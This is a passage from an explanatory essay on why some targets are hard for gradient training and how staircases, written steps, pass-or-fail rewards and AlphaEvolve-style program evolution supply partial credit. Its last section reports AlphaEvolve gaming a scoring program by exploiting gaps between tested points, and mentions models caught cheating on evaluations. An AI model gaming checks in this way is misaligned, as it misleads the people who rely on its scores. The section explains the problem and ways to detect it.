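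There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten switches from 100. If something confirmed each correct switch, as the clicking lock does for its dials, a learner would test at most 100 candidates for the first switch, 99 for the second and so on, or 955 in total. Sixty examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the right set, because each rules out about half of the wrong ones. But a search guided by the accuracy of its predictions gets no sign that it is getting closer, like a population on a flat fitness landscape or the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU.

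### What averages can reveal

A gradient is an average over training examples. Computer scientists call a request for such an average, answered with limited precision, a *statistical query*. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that no method restricted to statistical queries can learn parities efficiently. If a parity depends on k of the n inputs, the number of queries needed grows roughly as nᵏ.

Elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, can do much better. Each example gives an equation in odd-and-even arithmetic, and a little over 100 of these are normally enough to find the relevant switches. If even a small share of the lamp readings are wrong, elimination fails, and researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Several encryption schemes rely on this assumed difficulty.

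The limit also doesn't strictly apply to every neural network. It assumes that each average contains some error, and training on one example at a time doesn't fit that assumption exactly. Researchers have designed unusual networks whose training imitates other algorithms, including elimination. Experiments on networks of ordinary design, though, agree with the limit.

### Hidden progress on small parities

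Ordinary neural networks can learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network designs on problems with 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which only two, three or four affected the answer. With a suitable step size, every design solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. In most designs, the error stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

The evidence suggests that the network progresses gradually toward a solution rather than guessing at random until it gets lucky. With random guessing, some of a million runs should have finished almost immediately, but none did. How long a run took depended mostly on its starting parameters and hardly on which examples it saw. Wider networks were faster only up to a point, whereas doubling the number of simultaneous random guesses should halve the wait. Barak and colleagues also measured how far the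 weights had moved from their starting values, and found gradual progress throughout the time the loss was flat.

The progress is possible because a network tests many sets of inputs at once. A unit that adds up all the inputs and responds when the total is positive is very slightly correlated with many parities. Barak and colleagues give a formula for the gradient of such a unit when all its weights are equal. With 4 relevant inputs among 101 (the formula needs an odd number), the gradient is about 0.0004 on each relevant weight and about 32 times smaller on the others. This difference identifies the relevant inputs, but each example adds random noise of about 0.7, so training has to average about 3 million examples before the noise is as small as the signal. With ten relevant inputs, the gradient shrinks to 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the number of examples rises to 2 × 10¹⁴, more than the number of possible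 sets of ten inputs.

The partial credit isn't quite zero, but it shrinks so fast as k grows that following it takes about the minimum work the limit allows. There are only 27,405 ways to choose four relevant inputs from 30, fewer than the number of steps available to the networks. In the experiments, training time grew as a power of n that rose with k, and it grew even faster on larger problems.

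A bigger network can learn in less time without doing less computation. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, a 2026 paper, proves that a wide enough network can identify any parity from one sufficiently accurate gradient. For ten relevant inputs among 100, the paper's construction needs about 1.9 × 10¹³ hidden units, so the network in effect holds all the candidate parities at once.

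Removing local minima doesn't help either. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine their inputs pair by pair in a branching tree. They prove that if such a model can represent the target, a path leads from any imperfect setting of its parameters to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. Yet these models can represent every parity, so Kearns's limit applies to them. With n inputs, there is a saddle at the half-learned solution, near which the loss falls at best as the (n/2)th power of the distance. With 100 inputs, moving 0.1 away from it would lower the loss by something like 10⁻⁵⁰, which leaves no usable slope for finding the way down.

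### Targets that come with a staircase

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, made the problem easy by changing the target. If we write each input as +1 or −1, a parity is simply the product of the relevant inputs. Instead of the product of ten inputs alone, they asked a network to predict the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂x₃⋯x₁₀.

The first input is correlated with this sum, so the network can find it separately. It then only has to find which other input, multiplied by x₁, improves the prediction. With 100 inputs, there are 99 candidates for this term and 98 for the next, so the network can search through at most 955 candidates in total, which was impossible for the single product.

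A five-layer network with 30 inputs learned a sum of ten terms almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length. One of those terms was the product of ten inputs. When trained with the same settings on that product alone, the network learned nothing about it.

A target has the *staircase property* if, for every product of two or more inputs it contains, it also contains a product of all but one of those inputs. Abbe and colleagues proved that networks can learn such targets in time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms and the range of their coefficients. The proof covers sparsely connected networks trained one unit at a time, whereas the experiment used ordinary training.

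Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, loosened the condition. A target qualifies if its terms can be ordered so that each contains at most one input that no earlier term contained. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies, although it has no products of two or three inputs. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃ and x₄ first appear in the same term. For very wide two-layer networks and a fixed number of relevant inputs, they proved that the network can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d, the total number of inputs, only if the target meets this condition. The condition is also sufficient, except for rare targets whose symmetries stall training.

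In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extended this to targets with missing steps. The *leap* of a target is the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms add one, two and four new inputs, so the leap is 4. The three researchers conjecture that the number of training steps grows as d^(leap − 1), or as d if the leap is 1. The following examples apply this to three targets with ten relevant inputs.

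| Target | Leap | Steps grow as | Effect of doubling d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product of all ten | 10 | d⁹ | 512 times as many steps |
| The product of the first five, plus the product of all ten | 5 | d⁴ | 16 times |
| The full staircase | 1 | d | 2 times |

A single intermediate step helps a great deal. In one experiment with 100 inputs, the target was the sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new term, much like the saddle-to-saddle training of linear networks.

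They proved a narrower result than the conjecture. Their theorems cover inputs drawn from a bell curve, a particular family of targets, and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with a cap on the weights. They also proved that when the inputs are +1 or −1, any method that only measures correlations with the answer needs at least about d^leap queries. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), researchers have proved a similar lower bound for neural networks only under specific assumptions, such as noise in the gradient.

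The leap is also a poor measure of difficulty when many inputs are relevant. For example, the target might be the sum of all 100 inputs plus the product of an unknown 50 of them. Once the sum is learned, the product adds no new inputs, so the leap is 1. But learning the sum doesn't help identify which 50 inputs are in the product, and there are about 10²⁹ possibilities.

### Deeper staircases

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by requiring each new term to be a product of a few terms that the target already contains, or of a few single inputs. Each new term can then add many more inputs at once. Their main example contains products of two inputs, then of four, then of eight, and so on, with each product made by multiplying two from the level below. The number of inputs doubles at each level,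 so the product of 1,024 inputs takes only ten levels.

A network can provably learn such targets efficiently if its number of layers grows with the target's number of levels. If the number of layers is fixed, the units are smooth and the weights aren't too large, the network can't even represent the main example accurately once there are enough inputs. Such a network behaves like a polynomial made of short products, but at least a third of the target's variance comes from products of √d or more inputs.

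However, Ren and colleagues designed the deep network specifically for this problem. Each layer multiplies together features from the previous layer, and training keeps the products that correlate with the target and sets the other weights to zero. They therefore built cumulative selection into the network by hand, and extending the result to standard networks and ordinary training is still an open problem.

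Ordinary training adjusts all the layers together, which may sometimes help. Barak and colleagues found a deep network that learned a parity even though training it one layer at a time failed. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) describes a "deep staircase", in which information passed back from later layers reveals features that the first layer can't detect alone.

### Easier examples and written steps

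Training examples can also provide the staircase of intermediate steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of lookups. For example, someone who reads that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday can work out when John plays only if they already know that a quarterback plays football. In the paper's task, each chain alternates between k lookup tables given in the input and k hidden tables that the network has to learn.

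If all the examples are full-length chains, with k lookups of each kind, a learner restricted to statistical queries needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with k. Adding chains with one, two, four and so on up to k lookups of each kind lets a simplified transformer learn the task by gradient descent, with a number of examples that grows only polynomially with k and the size of the tables. Once it can follow a chain of four, it can treat a chain of eight as two chains of four. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for training on all the lengths mixed together, so the examples don't have to arrive in order of difficulty.

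Another way to restore partial credit is to show the working. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, split a parity into a tree of pairs. With eight relevant inputs, the network computes four products of two inputs, multiplies those in pairs, and then multiplies the last two results, for a total of seven steps. If there are 100 inputs in total, finding the right pair at every step means considering at most 36,785 pairs across all seven steps, compared with 1.9 × 10¹¹ possible sets of eight inputs.

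They prove that a simple one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if the loss counts errors at every step and the transformer sees the correct results of earlier steps. If it must rely on its own earlier results but has extra data for checking whether they make sense, it still learns in a number of updates that grows only logarithmically. When the loss counts only the final answer, they prove that small errors in the gradients, chosen to hinder learning, can make training fail unless the number of updates is enormous.

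In the first case, someone who already knows which inputs are relevant has to write out the intermediate results, and these give the answer away one piece at a time. Dembski's complaint about the weasel program would be fair here, but it would be less of a criticism, because teaching is meant to pass on what the teacher knows. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also finds a much better guarantee for learning parity with written steps than without them, but notes that the broader claim that a whole class of such functions can't be learned efficiently without the steps is still a conjecture in its general form.

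### How far natural data resemble staircases

Parity is hard partly because its inputs are fair coin tosses. Suppose each switch on the panel is up 90% of the time instead. Someone who knows nine of the ten relevant switches can assume the tenth is up and predict the lamp correctly 90% of the time. Knowing five gives 66%, and knowing none gives 55%. Each correct switch earns some credit, so a learner can improve one switch at a time. Real images and sentences are far from fair coin tosses, which is one reason to expect them to be easier to learn.

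There is little direct evidence, however. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proposes that the easy problems are those in which small parts of the solution are already correlated with the answer. As a test, it describes training a network to label photographs from a single patch of 3 × 3 pixels, and the patch carried some information about the label. It would have carried none if the label had been a parity over the whole image. This shows that the first step exists, but not that the later ones do. Abbe and colleagues' 2021 paper cites experiments on real datasets in which simple networks first fit a linear rule and then gradually improve on it, as they would on a staircase.

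*Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that natural data must be highly structured, because people and machines both learn real-world tasks. Furman and colleagues likewise infer from the success of training that practical targets have some property that the hardest targets lack. These arguments are convincing, but they apply only to what networks have managed to learn, and they don't show that the structure is a staircase. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists the structure of natural data as an open question.

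Hierarchy alone may not be enough to produce learning in stages. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to choose among 20 answers using two clues, one for the group and one for the answer within it. The model's loss stayed at the level of a guess among all 20 and then fell straight to nearly zero, with no sign that it learned to use one clue before the other. Natural language is also less regular than the hierarchies that theorists study, since sentences vary in how they branch and how deeply. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on such hierarchies, says there is still no complete theory of how gradient descent learns them across a network's layers.

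Staircases and parities can also occur in the same data. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks in language or programming contain small searches that resemble parity. If a task contains such a search, a network could learn the rest of the task while making no visible progress on the search. Its developers couldn't tell from the loss whether the network was about to succeed or would need a million times more training.

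## Language models: pass-or-fail rewards and the evolution of programs

Developers often train language models on long tasks by checking only the final answer, so a nearly correct solution gets no reward. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. If only a complete solution counts, the model succeeds about once in 10¹⁰ attempts. If a checker confirms each step before the model goes on to the next, each step takes about ten tries and the whole task takes about 100.

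Reinforcement learning differs from independent draws because it makes whatever the model did in successful attempts more likely. Later attempts start from the improved model, so the process is cumulative even if the reward is pass or fail. But it is hard to start when successes are rare. GRPO, one of the methods compared earlier with evolution strategies, makes a group of attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. In groups of 16, 81% include a success if each attempt has a 10% chance, but only about one group in 600 million does if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰.

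A model can also improve a great deal without earning any reward. If it doubled its chance of getting each step of a ten-step problem right from 10% to 20%, complete solutions would be 1,024 times as common but would still turn up only once in about 10 million attempts. An improvement from 50% to 60% per step is much easier to detect, because it raises the success rate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 165. A pass-or-fail reward therefore gives useful guidance to a model that is already fairly good, but almost none to a weak one.

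### How many bits a reward conveys

A pass-or-fail result can convey at most one bit, the same ceiling that Kimura put on a generation of selection. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of passing, p, is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. For the ten-step task the average is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ bits, because almost every attempt fails.

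*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the one-bit ceiling to estimate how much a model learns in training. In one experiment, a model with eight billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so it could have absorbed at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. When the researchers froze the model and trained only an add-on with three million parameters, it learned as well as when they trained all eight billion, as we would expect if there is so little to store. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts during training, which at one bit each comes to about two-thirds of a megabyte.

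The philosopher Toby Ord compares this with ordinary pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and gets feedback on every *token* (a word or part of a word). Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of training. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens, or perhaps a million on the longest tasks, before it gets a single pass or fail. Pretraining could therefore provide tens of thousands to millions of times as much information per token processed.

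These figures are upper limits, as Ord points out, and some bits are more useful than others. A bit about whether a proof works is more useful than one about the wording of a hasty online comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, describes the success of reinforcement learning as puzzling given such arguments. Part of the explanation may be that the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. If it uses a good method in one attempt out of 1,000, singling out that method takes only about 10 bits. This explanation applies only to methods the model already uses sometimes.

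Ord guesses that reinforcement learning improves the skills it targets without adding much breadth. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's benchmark results, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, he estimates that using 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning brings the same gain as using 100 times as much when the model answers. The research organisation Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) that the data behind this comparison are limited.

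### Tasks the model never solves at first

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that it never solves at the start. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds factories that sort robots by the strips of coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen solutions written in it. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject the rest.

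A Qwen model with four billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 similar puzzles with three kinds of reward. Each puzzle came with a set of test tapes, and a *full pass* meant sorting all of them correctly.

| Reward | Course of training | Full passes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full pass only | No progress | None |
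| Share of tests passed | Improved for about 100 steps, then stalled | Below 0.01% |
| Share of tests passed, then full pass only | Below 1% for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise | Nearly 100% |

Partial credit alone failed, perhaps because it also rewards programs that can't lead to a solution. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which the right answer is to reject. But the first stage made full passes common enough for the second stage to begin. At 768 attempts per training step, 450 steps include about 350,000 attempts. Even if only 0.01% of these were full passes, the model would have about 35 successes to learn from.

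Partial credit also has to lead toward the final solution. In place of the first stage, Sun and colleagues trained the model on easier puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. The model reached near-complete success on the target family after training on puzzles about matching patterns in the tape, but not after training on puzzles that treated the tape as a number and compared it with a threshold. The useful intermediate puzzles shared parts with the final solution, as the simpler logic functions in Avida did with EQU. On a harder family, the model never passed every test for a puzzle, even when rewarded for the share it passed.

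A staged reward isn't always necessary. On another set of tasks, the model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and it could already solve a few of the easy ones. With a full-pass reward from the start, its success rate on those tasks jumped to about 70% after roughly 200 steps.

Sun and colleagues present the *Manufactoria* result as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using methods it already has. Their evidence that the method was new is that the original model failed in all 12,800 attempts, but that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 4,300. At that rate, a model trained with rewards only for full passes would have succeeded once every five or six steps and would probably have started to learn, so the true rate was probably much lower. In principle, the original model could have written any of these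 programs by chance. Partial credit mattered because, with it, training produced solutions that the model would hardly ever have found through repeated attempts.

### How AlphaEvolve builds on earlier programs

A language model can also take part in cumulative selection without any change to its own parameters. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and a scoring program tests the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

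1. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring program.
2. The system picks a program to improve from its database, along with several others for inspiration.
3. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes changes.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

Keeping only the best program could trap the search on a local peak, so the database also preserves variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two methods for this. One keeps separate populations, called islands. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short program and the best long one.

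AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that found new solutions to the cap set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. More capable language models probably account for a large part of this improvement, though the systems also differ in other ways. Most random copying errors would break a program, but a language model proposes changes that make sense as code and draw on knowledge of the problem.

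In mathematics, the evolved program is often a search program. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) typically gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best mathematical object found so far. Progress therefore accumulated in both the programs and the objects. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the team tried 67 problems, improved slightly on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36.

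### Removing evolution

These results don't show how much the evolution contributed, since a strong language model might have found the same programs without it. Novikov and colleagues tested this by giving the model the same starting program every time, so that no attempt could build on another. They used two problems: finding ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps, and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. On both, the full system did clearly better for the same amount of computation.

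*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar test of an open-source system that used a smaller language model. The task was to fit circles of any size into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. With 32 circles, only the full version beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26, a simpler kind of evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full version.

However, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found much less benefit from code evolution when comparing it with two simpler methods. The first, independent sampling, repeatedly asks the language model for a complete program and keeps the best one. The second, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, regardless of their scores, before asking for the next batch.

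They tried nine of the problems DeepMind had tested AlphaEvolve on, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. AlphaEvolve isn't publicly available, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same instructions. Here are their results for five of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
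|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Over all nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost, so luck may have affected individual results. On another ten problems, in scheduling and planning, where each method could write 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

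The results differed in ten machine learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised evolutionary system, in only two, but sequential sampling did so in six. Seeing earlier programs therefore seems to have helped, even without selection for higher scores. These results count against the elaborate selection rules of systems like ShinkaEvolve more than against building on earlier work.

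The kissing number is the clearest exception to the success of the simple methods, but it is hard to interpret. AlphaEvolve reached 593, far above the 438 that both simple methods reached, but ShinkaEvolve, which also builds on its best programs, reached only 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its instructions. Better evidence that evolution helps on this problem comes from Novikov and colleagues' own test, which compared AlphaEvolve with and without evolution, using equal computation.

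### When a strong generator leaves little to add

The ten-step task shows why the benefit of accumulation can almost disappear. The table gives the average number of steps a model has to write, assuming that without confirmation it writes all ten in every attempt.

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps written if only the whole counts | Steps written if each is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 billion | 100 |
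| 50% | 10,240 | 20 |
| 90% | 29 | 11 |
| 99% | 11 | 10 |

At 90% per step, confirming each step cuts the work by less than two-thirds, and the extra work of checking or of processing longer instructions could easily cancel the saving. Sequential sampling adds this kind of work because the model has to read earlier programs before it writes a new one. The calculation also suggests why evolution can matter more with a weaker model or a longer task. A hundred steps at 90% each would all succeed only once in about 38,000 attempts.

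Even the independent samples rely on cumulative search in two ways. Training built the language model through many small steps, and many of the programs it writes run their own cumulative searches, for example by starting with a rough arrangement of circles and repeatedly improving it. Gideoni and colleagues therefore didn't show that single-step selection can solve these problems from scratch.

The choice of search space can matter more than the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the uncertainty inequality so that programs could explore a larger class of functions, all three methods improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. Months of computing under the old formulation might not have produced that gain, because the better functions weren't among the candidates. ZIB, a mathematical institute in Berlin, reports that researchers beat AlphaEvolve on circle packing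 by writing good formulations for a conventional solver. People still do most of the work of formulating problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Accumulation can also stop helping because the model stops producing new ideas. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested the evolution of programs that predict the properties of molecules. When the language model relied only on its training, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 in the first generation and did not improve after that. When the system could also look up research, the score reached 0.815 by the fifth generation.

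### Climbing a flawed score

A search that keeps whatever scores well also keeps programs that exploit mistakes in the scoring. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in AlphaEvolve and called it a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. A computer can't test every point, so the scoring program tested a finite set of them, and AlphaEvolve exploited the gaps between them instead of solving the problem.

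A simple function shows how large such a gap can be. Suppose a scoring program checks that a function isn't negative at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at each of these points, but it is negative everywhere between them and falls as low as −1.

Cumulative selection makes such loopholes easier to reach for the same reason it makes good solutions easier to reach. If exploiting a flaw takes ten changes and each raises the score a little, a search that keeps its gains can find them one at a time, while independent draws have to produce all ten at once. The same scoring program may therefore work well with a weak search and fail with a stronger one. A high score from the stronger search is weaker evidence of a good solution, because that search has had more opportunity to find the flaws.

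Random error in the score causes a similar problem, even without a loophole. Gideoni and colleagues also used search methods to design *scaffolds*, programs that make several calls to a language model to answer a question. The methods chose scaffolds by their accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest, and the winners lost more than 10 percentage points on the 2025 contest. A simple scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer lost only about 5 points, so the 2025 contest was probably harder, but the added difficulty doesn't explain the whole drop.

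Luck could account for the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a scaffold's measured accuracy typically varies by about 2.2 points when each question is tried three times, as it was here. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the top scorer's measured accuracy would on average be about 5 points above its true accuracy. Retesting the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly led to a better choice.

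Retesting removes luck but not a systematic flaw, because −sin²(10πx) will pass the same check every time. Catching such a flaw requires a different kind of check. For one geometrical problem, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's construction to a second AI system, which wrote a proof that the construction worked. A third system put the proof into a form that a computer could verify line by line. Few tasks outside mathematics allow such an exact check. The US standards agency NIST says that scoring programs for AI evaluations must measure what the evaluator intends and resist gaming. It also says that evaluators have already caught models cheating.

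Partial credit can make this problem worse, because it often replaces the real goal with something easier to measure. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders and got better and faster results than they expected from counting how many touched. But cylinders can be close together without touching, just as a *Manufactoria* program can pass many tests without solving the puzzle. Sun and colleagues dealt with this by giving partial credit until full solutions began to appear, and then rewarding only full solutions.
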